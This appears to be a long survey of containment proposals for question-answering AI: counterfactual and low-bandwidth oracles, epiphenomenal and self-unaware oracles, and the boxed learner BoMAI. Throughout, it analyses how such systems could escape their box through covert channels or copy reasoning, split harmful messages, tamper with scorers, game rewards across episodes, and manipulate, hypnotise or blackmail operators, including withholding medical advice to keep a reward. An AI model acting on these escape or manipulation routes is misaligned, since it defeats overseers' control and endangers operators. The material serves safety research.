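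An obvious objection to the design is that its answers describe a world in which nobody read them. How much this matters depends on the question. A published forecast barely affects tomorrow's weather. If the forecast is a warning, people want to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that they can act. But a forecast about a company whose customers follow the oracle may be badly wrong. Dai points out that an oracle used to warn of disasters can't learn to predict one severe enough to disable its own scoring system, so the lack of warnings about the worst cases might be falsely reassuring.

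### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but requires the oracle to choose from a short fixed list, L, of answers that the designers know or strongly suspect to be safe. To allow more general messages, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, though the paper gives no method for making that estimate.

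Every answer earns a score, so a thousand questions yield a thousand scored answers instead of ten. If L is a list of companies and the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the score can be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle must also be myopic, or it might spread a dangerous message over several answers.

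An oracle that chooses from 1,024 answers conveys 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). That is too little for an argument or a computer program, but an oracle with bad motives could still pick whichever answer suited it. If acting on one of the answers would cause a disaster, a random choice would select it about 0.1% of the time, but the oracle could select it every time. The design's safety therefore depends on the worst answer in the list and on what people do with it. The 10-bit limit also assumes that the chosen answer is the only signal. If the operators notice whether the reply took more or less than a minute, they receive an eleventh bit through one of Lampson's covert channels.

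Because people read the answer before the outcome is known, a low-bandwidth oracle can make its own forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle says nothing is still the best answer when it speaks. For example, an oracle might be asked which of three shares will rise most in a week, when they would otherwise change by +3%, +2% and −1%. If being named adds half a percentage point, the first share is still the only right answer. If being named adds 5 points, whichever share the oracle names will win, so all three answers score equally well.

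Long answers bring back the danger that separately safe messages may be harmful together. Suppose designers trust no message longer than 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before starting the second oracle. If they can check only the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message that gets both released. Each oracle has only 32 possible messages, all safe on their own, but these form 1,024 pairs that nobody has vetted.

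### Questions that work under these rules

In July 2019 Armstrong offered prizes for safe and useful questions to put to either design. His *Contest* (2019) asked entrants to specify how long an episode would last and how the oracle would get its score by the end. When one entrant proposed asking for the most likely explanation of why we see no aliens, Armstrong pointed him back to this rule, since nobody could score the answer on any definite date.

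According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best questions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai won the $350 prize in this category. One of his entries asks the oracle to predict the most popular posts in some future period on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. If the answer is erased unread, researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how closely the prediction resembles them. Otherwise, people read the prediction and get the research early. The question is attractive because the oracle predicts ordinary human writing, which limits the danger, though it also limits the benefit. The scoring program is the weak point because, as Dai noted, an answer might attack it if it were a learned model, in which case a simpler measure would be needed.

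The successful questions for the low-bandwidth oracle had answers that are hard to find but easy to check. William_S, who shared the prize with Dai, proposed asking for criticism of a plan to build a safe AI. People list lines of thought and the oracle picks one. They then spend equal time on that one and on another picked at random, and the oracle earns its reward if they judge its choice more useful. Dai suggested asking for the location and type of the most serious bug in a piece of software, which experts could then check. A bad answer to either question would mostly waste some time.

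In Dai's more ambitious winning entry, the oracle would say where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. It would choose from map coordinates combined with places to look, such as a basement or a browser history. This stretches the idea of a short list, because dividing the Earth's surface into squares 10 metres across gives about 5 trillion entries, or 42 bits, even without the places to look. A false lead would also send investigators to somebody's home.

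Comparison with a random choice makes some vague questions answerable. Armstrong's example is choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. People fund the team the oracle names and another team picked at random, and reward the oracle if its team does better over the year. The judges can decide for themselves what counts as better, but knowing which team the oracle chose may bias them. One entrant proposed a way to prevent this bias for a similar question about scientific experiments. The oracle would rank a million experiments, and a program would keep the ranking secret while people carried out three of the experiments, picked at random. Experts would then rank the three by how much practical knowledge they had produced, and the oracle would score only if its order matched theirs.

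### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid repeating a question after its answer has been erased. The first oracle forecasts F on the assumption that its own answer goes unread. If someone then asks a second oracle the same question, there is a 99% chance, at the erasure rate used above, that people read the second answer. The first oracle is then forecasting a world that contains another oracle's forecast, so self-fulfilling predictions are possible again. People want the value of F when both answers go unread. Armstrong and Levinstein had noted the underlying difficulty in a 2015 footnote, which said that people who found the signal blocked would probably just try again.

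In one of Armstrong's sample questions for the contest, the programmers therefore wait a month after an erasure before asking any oracle about the same share price. They could instead have the oracle assume that every repeat is erased too. But if each of ten attempts has a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, the chance that all ten are erased is 1 in 10²⁰, and the oracle would be forecasting the price in a world where people had seen ten blanks in a row and presumably thought the machine was broken.

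Even if nobody repeats a question, separate groups may run their own oracles on the same market. A commenter on Dai's essay pointed out that erasing one group's forecast leaves the others in circulation. The oracles then learn from episodes in which other oracles' forecasts moved prices, and may come to make manipulative predictions. To prevent this, the groups would have to use the same random draw, so that all the forecasts are erased together.

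Evan Hubinger's contest entry relies on repeated questioning. When the oracle's answer is erased, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle is scored on how well it predicted that person's answer. Dai worried that the oracle might shape its smaller answers to make the main one easier to predict. Christiano replied that this isn't a problem if the oracle is optimizing only for the current question. Rewarding the oracle only when all the smaller answers are erased as well would remove the worry, but people would then have to answer every question without its help. If each question led to ten smaller ones, the fourth level down alone would have 10,000 questions.

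The contributor cousin_it won $150 for finding a flaw that doesn't depend on the oracle having a bad motive. Suppose people promise that, if an erasure happens, they will write a message a week later and make it as useful as they can, and they ask the oracle to predict that message. If a hostile AI would take over during that week and write the message instead, an accurate oracle will reproduce that AI's message, and people will read it. If people use oracles regularly, each week's message may include a prediction of the next week's, so the text could come from an AI that arises decades later.

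cousin_it accepted a rule that breaks this chain. Whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure, people stop using oracles for N days, and insurance compensates anyone who needed an answer. Because the oracle forecasts the N days after an erasure, the rule prevents later oracles from passing anything back to it. But a hostile AI that arises within those N days can still write the message directly. It would have to spend effort in its own world to help a counterpart in another, which some kinds of AI might not do.

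### What the scoring leaves open

The derivation of the counterfactual oracle's best answer treats P(E), the probability of erasure, as a constant. If the oracle could influence that probability, its incentive would depend on the scoring rule. Under squared error no score is above 0, so the oracle would do best by making sure people always read its answers. Under a rule that awards up to 1 for accuracy, it would gain from more erasures, and raising their probability from 1% to 50% would multiply its expected reward by fifty. Adding a constant to a scoring rule never changes which answer is best, but it can change whether the oracle gains from more erasures or fewer. Designers therefore need a source of randomness that the oracle can neither predict nor affect.

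They also need a scorer that the oracle can't corrupt. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume one. Replying to Dai, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the score comes from a physical machine, which the oracle's output might affect. Making that machine hard to hack runs into the same problems as boxing, since the system inside may still be looking for a weakness. Dai answered that storing the output in memory and calculating its distance from the correct answer leaves far less to attack than showing it to a person. That seems right, but he later saw a deeper problem. A system that minimises its true error and a system that minimises whatever number the scorer reports behave identically until one of them gets a chance to tamper, so the designers can't tell from scores alone which one they have trained.

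The reward formula also has no term for what the oracle does while working out o, such as sending a signal through a gap in its box. Dai raises another risk in objecting to the claim that the two designs are "both safe and useful". An oracle that can't predict a human author exactly might rely on a rough model of a person whose values aren't quite human, and people would then be reading that model's advice.

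Both designs also depend on the oracle optimising only for the current episode. Most of a counterfactual oracle's answers reach readers, who may change what they ask next, and some of those later questions will be scored. A commenter called Ofer described a training method that would favour a system that exploited this. The method leaves the system unchanged after a successful episode and scrambles it completely after a failed one. Suppose one system answers honestly and succeeds 90% of the time, while another steers people towards questions that it always gets right. The honest system has about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty scored episodes intact, while the other is certain to survive. Christiano replied that this method is not really episodic, because it selects for success over the whole run, and that most algorithms in common use are known to optimise, at least roughly, the reward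 within each episode. Ofer agreed that his argument didn't apply to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by small corrections, but thought that it still applied to evolutionary methods. Hubinger added that even ordinary training might produce a system that optimises for later episodes, if such systems are simpler or easier to find.

Dai concluded that training would have to produce a quite strange system, one that minimises its real error but acts as if it had no influence on the correct answer, even when it could gain that influence by breaking out of its box. Armstrong and others had already begun to explore oracles that believe they have no such influence.

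## Oracles that believe they have no effect on the world, 2018 to 2020

The counterfactual oracle's scoring does not stop it from using a gap in its box to get more computing power while it works out an answer. In *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) suggested dealing with this by changing the oracle's beliefs instead of its goals. An epiphenomenal oracle is certain that nothing it does can affect the world it observes. SilentCal, a reader of the forum LessWrong and not a professional researcher, labelled the idea "Likely wrong, but I don't know how".

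### The anvil problem

The proposal uses a known defect in AIXI, the general agent that Hutter defined over all computable environments. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. Such a program can describe the computer that AIXI runs on, but it cannot express that events in the world might change how AIXI chooses its next action, or stop it choosing at all. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think the game is simulating him. An AIXI with a robot body could not work out that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would end it, so it might eventually do so.

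Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* considers the obvious repairs. Engineers could give AIXI a scanner that reads its own transistors. AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output but would still be confident that damage to the transistors couldn't corrupt its memories. Engineers could also punish it for approaching a cliff. It would then avoid similar places, but it would have learned only that cliffs bring small punishments, and it might still jump to see if a large reward was at the bottom.

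Hutter apparently doesn't expect the problem to matter in practice. According to a commenter who had discussed it with him, an agent with a camera would see its own hand writing and form a model of its body that way, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. If he is right, this kind of learning would help robots but could make SilentCal's oracle unsafe, since the oracle's safety depends on it not learning what it is.

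The oracle must also overlook more of its own influence than AIXI does. AIXI expects its actions to change the world, but an epiphenomenal oracle must treat its environment as passive in Hutter's sense, unaffected by anything the machine does, including the calculations it runs before it answers.

### Why the oracle would ignore an open door

SilentCal's oracle gives the correct answer because it values correct output for its own sake. It doesn't expect the answer to affect the researchers. It also models its own hardware as pure logic, so it assumes a calculation will give the right result whatever happens to the chips. These beliefs would ruin a robot, but an oracle has few ways to damage itself and no particular reason to look for them.

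Suppose the oracle expects an accuracy score of 0.80 from the hardware it has. It could use some of its computing time to switch memory cells in a pattern that sends out a radio signal, to try to take over other computers. If that failed, the lost time would reduce the score to 0.79, and if it worked, the extra computing power would raise the score to 0.95. The attempt raises the expected score if its chance of success is above 1 in 16. An epiphenomenal oracle puts the chance at exactly zero, so it doesn't make the attempt. A low but positive probability would give weaker protection, because evidence could push it above 1 in 16.

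The example depends on the signal taking computing time. If it took none, the two options would tie, and the oracle would have no reason to avoid sending it. The oracle also has no reason to prevent accidents, because it ignores the holes in its box instead of avoiding them.

When cousin_it asked how this differed from the counterfactual oracle, SilentCal replied that Armstrong's design works through the AI's goal and doesn't limit how the oracle arrives at its answer. The epiphenomenal design constrains the AI's model of the world, so it covers the AI's reasoning as well as its answers. SilentCal doubted that a goal alone could do this. Designers would need either a goal safe enough for an AI that acts freely or a conventional box that a superintelligence couldn't break.

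The approach only works if designers can constrain the system's world model. SilentCal thought this might be possible for an explicitly Bayesian system like AIXI, but not for one that tries things at random and repeats whatever gets results.

### An AI just like itself

If an oracle believes it has no effect on the world but does affect it, it may see the results and need another explanation for them. In SilentCal's example, the oracle wants to do a calculation that would take too long on its own hardware. It accidentally creates a worldwide network of hijacked computers, which does the calculation and sends back the result. The oracle can't conclude that it caused this, so it concludes that the world contains a physical AI just like itself, the nearest explanation its beliefs allow.

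The oracle could reach the same conclusion just by seeing researchers talk to an AI. It might then work out what computer that AI runs on and how to exploit it. It would even decide that the AI is wrong to believe it has no effect on the world. The oracle could end up knowing everything it needs to escape except that the AI it sees is itself.

This creates a risk of "acausal" cooperation, in which agents that can't influence each other coordinate because they know they reason alike. The oracle might try to escape because it expects its copy to make the same choice. Since the copy is really the oracle, the oracle would escape.

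Whether this happens depends on how the oracle makes decisions. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory judges it by what one would expect to be true on learning that one had taken it. Suppose an attempt takes the oracle 1 unit of effort, and an escape by the copy would give the oracle results worth 10.

| The oracle's choice | If the copy tries to escape | If the copy stays put |
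|---|---|---|
| Try to escape | 9 | −1 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 |

An oracle that follows causal decision theory doesn't try to escape, because not trying is better by 1 whatever the copy does. An oracle that follows evidential decision theory and expects the copy to match it compares 9 if both try with 0 if neither does, so it tries to escape. SilentCal expected the oracle to reason causally. It would like its copy to escape but wouldn't make an effort it thought useless. The copy would reason the same way, so neither would try.

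SilentCal based this on a paper about "reflective oracles", a mathematical device that, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, allows a version of AIXI to consider environments as hard to compute as itself. These oracles are unrelated to question-answering AIs. SilentCal read the paper as arriving at causal decision theory, but the agent in the paper has unlimited computing power, so its behaviour is weak evidence about an oracle that somebody could build.

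Wyeth and Hutter's own variant, "joint AIXI", shows how an agent could lose causal reasoning. It predicts its own actions by the same method as its observations. They find that this amounts to a kind of evidential decision theory, because hypotheses that predicted an action gain weight when the agent considers taking it. Suppose joint AIXI gives equal probability to a world where a matching AI escapes and a world where none does. If an escape attempt has probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, considering an attempt raises the probability of the first to 90%. An oracle that learned to predict its own behaviour in this way could come to treat an escape attempt as evidence for an outcome it prefers.

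### Escaping without believing in it

SilentCal's larger worry was that the false belief might correct itself, for instance if the oracle built a helper program that tried things at random and repeated whatever worked. Such a program might test different ways of arranging calculations in memory and keep the fastest. If one arrangement in a thousand leaked a signal that brought in outside computing power, the program would eventually find it and keep using it. The oracle's belief that it has no effects wouldn't prevent this, because the program doesn't use that belief.

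A year later Steven Byrnes proposed a design similar to the epiphenomenal oracle in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. His system has no beliefs about its own influence, because its world model contains no concept of "me". It might read news stories about a supercomputer in Mexico without realising that it is running on that machine. People would query it through a simple program that requests, for example, the least improbable scenario in which somebody cures cancer within ten years.

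Byrnes argued that such a system would protect itself only by chance. He contrasted it with evolving bacteria, which stumble on ways of surviving and then keep them, and with an AI that plans its survival from the start. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* objected that selection could also act on whole projects, because if people shut down some oracles and keep others, the survivors will tend to be those whose accidental biases helped keep them running. Byrnes answered that engineers copy the features they like from one camera to the next and nobody finds that alarming, to which the commenter replied that cameras don't learn.

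How an AI is trained may decide whether it stays ignorant of itself. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that machine learning systems are ignorant of themselves by default, since they treat data about themselves like any other data. Evan Hubinger disagreed, arguing that a system that has to predict itself needs both machinery for making predictions and a model of that machinery. Training tends to favour simple systems, and a system that uses the same machinery for both is simpler, but in doing so it effectively identifies itself with the thing it models. John_Maxwell replied that noticing a similarity isn't the same as recognising oneself, just as a person can know that all staplers work alike without thinking they are all the same stapler.

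Lukas Finnveden raised a different objection. If designers train a predictor on the results of its live forecasts, they will favour versions that account for their own influence, because those versions' forecasts come true more often. He and John_Maxwell found that they had been imagining different kinds of training. Finnveden agreed that a system probably wouldn't learn to account for its influence if it trained only on data it couldn't affect and its designers then froze it. That is more restrictive than it sounds, because a frozen system can't learn from its mistakes in use.

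### What the false belief does to the answers

Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, thought it risky to build in a flaw on purpose, because an AI with distorted beliefs about the world might behave even worse if it escaped. SilentCal replied that if an AI with sound beliefs escaped, the outcome would already be about as bad as possible.

The effect on ordinary predictions may be smaller than expected, because the imagined copy fills the oracle's role. If the oracle is asked how investors will react to its forecast, it can predict how they will react to the copy's. But it must first predict what the copy will say, and the copy is also trying to predict its own copy. John_Maxwell describes a similar "hall of mirrors" and suggests that a practical system would end it by using a rough model of itself. The copy doesn't help the oracle answer questions about its own calculations. An oracle that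 models its hardware as pure logic would expect a power cut to stop the copy but not itself.

The answers also remain dangerous, as SilentCal acknowledged. For one company in Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulation, the counterfactual oracle would forecast 6, while an epiphenomenal oracle would forecast the fixed point, 10.5. The epiphenomenal oracle believes that the public reads the copy's forecast, so it predicts what the company will earn after that. The copy reasons the same way, and their forecasts agree only at the fixed point. The oracle therefore gives forecasts that are accurate once people have read them, including self-fulfilling ones. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, its beliefs give it no reason to avoid the harmful ones.

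A predictor can reach a self-fulfilling forecast without having any idea of a copy. Vanessa Kosoy showed this in a reply to John_Maxwell. Each day a system forecasts either A or B, choosing at random according to the probabilities it has learned. If it forecasts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it forecasts B, then B always happens. The system assumes that B has a fixed probability that its forecasts don't affect. If it forecasts B a fraction f of the time, B actually happens with frequency

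f + 0.01 · (1 − f),

which is greater than f unless f is already 1. Starting from 50%, for instance, B happens 50.5% of the time, so the system learns to forecast it slightly more often. Kosoy argues that it will end up forecasting B essentially every time. If B is a bank run, the system has made bank runs routine without ever trying to cause one.

For this reason SilentCal wanted a separate method to make the answers safe, such as Armstrong's. The two designs complement each other, because erasing answers removes the reward for influencing readers, and the oracle's belief that it has no effect removes its reason to look for gaps in the box.

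### Why a real machine can't stand outside the world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains why it is hard to make this belief hold. It contrasts a "dualistic" agent, Alexei, who is playing a video game, with an "embedded" agent, Emmy, who is acting in real life. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy has no clear boundary between herself and her world. She is smaller than the world she is trying to understand, is made of the same materials, and can examine and change herself.

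AIXI is dualistic in a strict mathematical sense, since no computer can run it, while a computer could run any of the environments it considers. Any oracle that people build will be embedded. As well as answering, it will give off heat, draw power and take a certain time to reply. To make the oracle certain that its outputs have no effect, its designers would have to decide which of these physical events count as outputs. Copies make this harder. *Embedded Agency* asks whether a robot should act as if it were steering another robot with the same program and the same experiences, and says it depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". The same question arises for SilentCal's oracle and its imagined copy.

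The design may still be possible, because a false belief can govern behaviour, but the belief is hard to create and maintain. One commenter on Byrnes's proposal agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but thought nobody had any idea how to build one. Byrnes conceded that one of his examples was wrong. He had assumed that if an ideal computer searched for the program that best predicts the internet, the program it found would have no sense of self. The program might have one even if the search does not. He replaced the proposal with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note there that he was no longer excited about this direction.

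### Keeping one fact out of a model

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical limit on what an AI models, and leaving out the AI's own influence is a special case of it. The AI either doesn't model some part of reality or models it only in a deliberately crude way. If it can examine and change itself, it must also not want to remove the limit. The Arbital article's main example is a "behaviorist genie", which understands materials and technology but can't model human minds, or possibly its own, in detail. This would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its users.

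Yudkowsky objects that most facts are connected to many others. An AI might have to predict everything in a town except what is in your basement. To forecast your electricity bill and your deliveries, it may build something that does the same job as a model of the basement without officially being one. Similarly, in mathematics, an AI forbidden to know whether 333 is prime would also have to avoid noticing that the number's digits add up to 9, and couldn't safely multiply 3 by 111.

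An oracle's influence has at least as many connections. News reports mention its answers, people act on them, and its later data include the results. Removing evidence of this influence beforehand is hard, as removing evidence is even in simpler cases. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* had worked for a company that removed personal details from advertising data well enough to meet the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow down any customer's identity to about three people.

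An AI might also notice the gap. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a forum post, describes an AI that its designers have prevented from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI finds a strange block in its thinking and realises that its makers probably put it there for good reasons. It removes the block anyway, because it can't otherwise rule out that a hostile intelligence put it there and is posing as its makers. The post presents this as only one scenario. The scenario is less convincing for an oracle that cares only about correct output and can't rewrite itself, though even that oracle would have a reason to remove a block that made its answers worse.

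Yudkowsky acknowledged that an imperfect exclusion might be good enough for some purposes, especially if the AI didn't have to predict everything else as well as possible. A crude model of human psychology might make manipulation much harder even if it left some possible. SilentCal's oracle has less room for error, because it already knows how the physical AI could escape and needs only to realise that it is that AI. A prior that merely favours models confined to the machine's room is less extreme because it doesn't require the AI to be certain of something false.

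## A boxed learner whose rewards end when the door opens, 2019 to 2025

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a learning system with a prior of this kind. Like the epiphenomenal oracle, BoMAI should conclude that influencing the outside world is pointless, but in its case the conclusion is supposed to be true. An earlier version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, says that BoMAI is, to its authors' knowledge, the first reinforcement learner (a system that learns from rewards) that is indifferent, in the limit, to gaining power in the outside world.

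### The room and the button

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes of a fixed number of steps. At each step, BoMAI displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The next episode begins only when an operator is back inside and the door has locked. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.

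The operator sits in a glass box inside a concrete box, which is inside a second concrete box with a cage that blocks radio signals. A near-vacuum separates each box from the next. The computer is built into a wall so that the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this setup.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.8 at each, for a total of 8. A plan that sends the operator out after step 4 to seize control of the reward system earns only 3.2. A learner that also counted later episodes might still choose this plan, because earning 10 instead of 8 in each later episode would make up the lost 4.8 within three episodes. BoMAI ignores those later rewards, so the plan only lowers the total it is maximising.

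A causal influence diagram shows the same thing. Within an episode, arrows lead from BoMAI's action to the state of the room, and from there to the reward and the room's next state. The outside world has a separate chain of states, connected to the room's chain only between episodes, when the operator leaves and returns. An action in episode 7 can therefore affect the room through the outside world only from episode 8 onward, when the rewards for episode 7 are already final.

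An agent can have an intervention incentive on something it cannot affect, such as gravity. A control incentive is narrower because it requires a path from the agent's action, through that part of the world, to a reward the agent is maximising. BoMAI's diagram has no such path through the outside world, but it does have one through the operator, whose opinion determines the reward.

BoMAI therefore does not need all the independence assumptions. Its answers may affect the operator's next question and even the operator's scoring. The room only prevents it from increasing its reward within the episode through effects on the outside world.

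### How BoMAI learns and when it asks for help

BoMAI begins with a huge set of world-models. Each one takes the history and the next action, and gives a probability for every possible reply and reward. As data arrive, BoMAI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the models that best predicted the data. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans the actions that would earn the most reward if that model were correct.

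It must sometimes explore as well, and a very curious learner could be dangerous. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post where Cohen presented a draft and answered objections, he noted that such a learner would have to try killing everyone just to check that this wasn't a cheat code. BoMAI instead hands exploration to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses all the actions for an episode. The probability of this is

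min(1, η · G),

where η is a constant that the designers choose and G is the expected information gain. G measures how far BoMAI expects a mentor-led episode to shift its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor behaves. To calculate it, BoMAI averages over all its models, weighted by their current probabilities.

For example, suppose two models are equally likely and one episode with the mentor would settle which is right. G is then about 0.69, using natural logarithms. If BoMAI were already 99% sure of one model, G would be 0.056. With η = 1, the chance of calling the mentor would fall from 69% to about 6%.

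### Reward at human level

The first main result depends on an assumption called Prior Support, which requires that BoMAI initially assign a probability above zero to both the true environment and the mentor's actual way of choosing actions. The priors must also have finite entropy, meaning that BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty.

Cohen and colleagues first prove that the squares of the exploration probabilities, added up over all episodes, have a finite expected total. If p is the probability of exploring, the expected information from an episode is at least p · G, and G is at least p/η, so each episode yields at least p²/η. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the expected total of the squares must be finite too. The theorem still allows the mentor's visits to continue forever. For example, a probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy it, because the squares add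 up to about 1.64, even though the probabilities themselves have no finite sum.

They then prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's:

lim inf (BoMAI's expected reward − mentor's expected reward) ≥ 0, with probability 1.

For any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin only finitely often. The proof first shows that BoMAI learns to predict the results of the mentor's actions correctly, since otherwise it would still have something to learn and would keep calling the mentor. It also learns to predict the results of its own actions, which it sees constantly. Because it chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, it can't keep doing noticeably worse than the mentor.

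"Human level" refers to the rewards an operator gives, which may not reflect the quality of the work. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than people, but they call this speculation. They also accept that BoMAI is hopelessly impractical to run, because its models must include a model of the entire world.

### A wrong model that fits all the data

The causal diagram describes the real room, but BoMAI plans with a model it has learned. Two models can fit everything that has happened so far and still predict different results if BoMAI tried something new.

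One model might define the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number stored in a particular memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models predict every reward perfectly. But the second gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world. BoMAI could trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that ends with somebody changing the number in that cell to the maximum. Under the second model, the episode that had just finished would then have earned the maximum reward.

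More data of the same kind can't show which model is correct, because Bayes' rule changes the relative weight of two models only when they give different probabilities to what happens. If the memory-cell model starts out three times as probable as the correct one, it will still be three times as probable after a million episodes without tampering. The convergence theorems don't help either, since they cover only the actions that BoMAI and the mentor take. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with "nice" properties does not guarantee an agent that behaves "nicely". BoMAI's prior therefore has to favour the right kind of model.

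### Charging for memory

Each of BoMAI's world-models is a program with two working memories. One has unlimited space, but the program can write to it only between episodes. The other has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and is the only one available while the program predicts an episode's replies and rewards.

A model of the real room can handle this easily by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode, then using the unlimited memory to update that world's state before the next one. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards must instead track those events in the small memory, so it should need more cells. If BoMAI plans with a model in which the outside world is frozen until the rewards are final, it has no reason to try to change that world.

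The prior multiplies each model's weight by

β^(ℓ + log₂ S),

where β is between 0 and 1 and S is the number of internal states in the program. The second term is there because a program could otherwise use extra internal states as hidden memory. With β = 0.01, each additional cell reduces a model's weight to a hundredth, so five additional cells reduce it to one ten-billionth.

This penalty also favours models that are too crude. Suppose a crude model needs five fewer cells than the true one, but each episode's data are twice as likely under the true model. With β = 0.01, the true model needs 34 episodes to overtake the crude one, and with β = 0.0001 it needs 67. A harsher penalty gives a stronger long-run guarantee but can leave BoMAI relying on poor models for longer.

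### Unambitiousness in the limit

The second result concerns "benign" models, which are roughly those where the quantity treated as reward does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions could affect. A model is benign if it treats the number the operator types as reward, but not if it treats the later contents of a memory cell as reward.

The Space Requirements Assumption says that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more space than the true one. "Accurate" refers to predictions about what follows from BoMAI's actual behaviour. Given this assumption and Prior Support, Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The argument has four steps:

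1. BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes accurate and stays accurate.
2. If β is small enough, then very probably, from some episode on, that model needs no more space than the true one.
3. By the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign needs more space than the true one.
4. From then on, the most probable model must therefore be benign.

The proof shows that if the true model starts with more than 100 times the combined weight of all the models that need more space, the chance that larger models keep returning to the top is below 1%. But designers can't check that ratio without knowing the size of the true model. For any fixed β, some chance of failure remains, and the theorem doesn't establish when the safe period begins. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer running the algorithm.

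### How much memory do bigger worlds need?

To see whether their assumption was plausible, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard for simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. For each task, they picked the smallest neural network that scored above the median. They measured a task's size by how many numbers describe its state, and a network's memory by the width of its widest hidden layer.

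| Task | Numbers describing the state | Width of widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Walker | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal Walker (hardcore) | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks generally went with wider networks, which is weak evidence for the assumption. The two largest tasks have states of the same size, yet one task's network is four times as wide as the other's. Leaderboard entrants also have little reason to make their networks as small as possible. Finally, these networks choose actions, whereas the assumption is about predicting an environment.

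The closest test would compare two environments, one containing everything in the other and more. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as the next step but found no existing data on it. They present their results as preliminary, mainly to show that the assumption is testable.

### Manipulating the person in the room

The discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* raised several problems that the theorems don't address. Dai pointed out that BoMAI would manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed, because his result rules out goals in the outside world but doesn't guarantee anything about what happens to the operator. After this exchange, he changed his term for the system from "benign" to "unambitious".

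Dai also gave an example in which ending rewards when the door opens creates a bad incentive. If an operator who needs emergency treatment describes their symptoms and asks whether they need it, BoMAI would say "no", because a "yes" would make the operator leave and the remaining steps would earn no reward.

Dai thought there was more than a 90% chance that, in long enough conversations, the best way to earn reward would be to do something like hypnotise the operator or instil a worldview that made them generous. The operator might then spread dangerous ideas outside. Cohen replied that BoMAI would have no reason to choose ideas for their effects outside the room, and that a devoted operator would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident. If operators did come out hypnotised, designers could add a second operator who could only watch the first and end the episode.

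Dai objected that repeated repairs would make people more likely to eventually hit on a catastrophic form of manipulation. If one form in a thousand were catastrophic, a single failure would carry a 0.1% risk, but a hundred failures, each with a new form drawn at random, would carry a risk of nearly 10%. Cohen doubted this, and they didn't settle the point. Cohen's argument is a good reason to expect catastrophic forms to be rare, but if any exist, Dai is right that repeated attempts add to the risk.

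BoMAI could also try blackmail, threatening to harm the outside world unless the operator rewarded it. Cohen and colleagues answer that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. That seems a reasonable defence against an open threat, but an operator who does nothing also makes no use of BoMAI's answers.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

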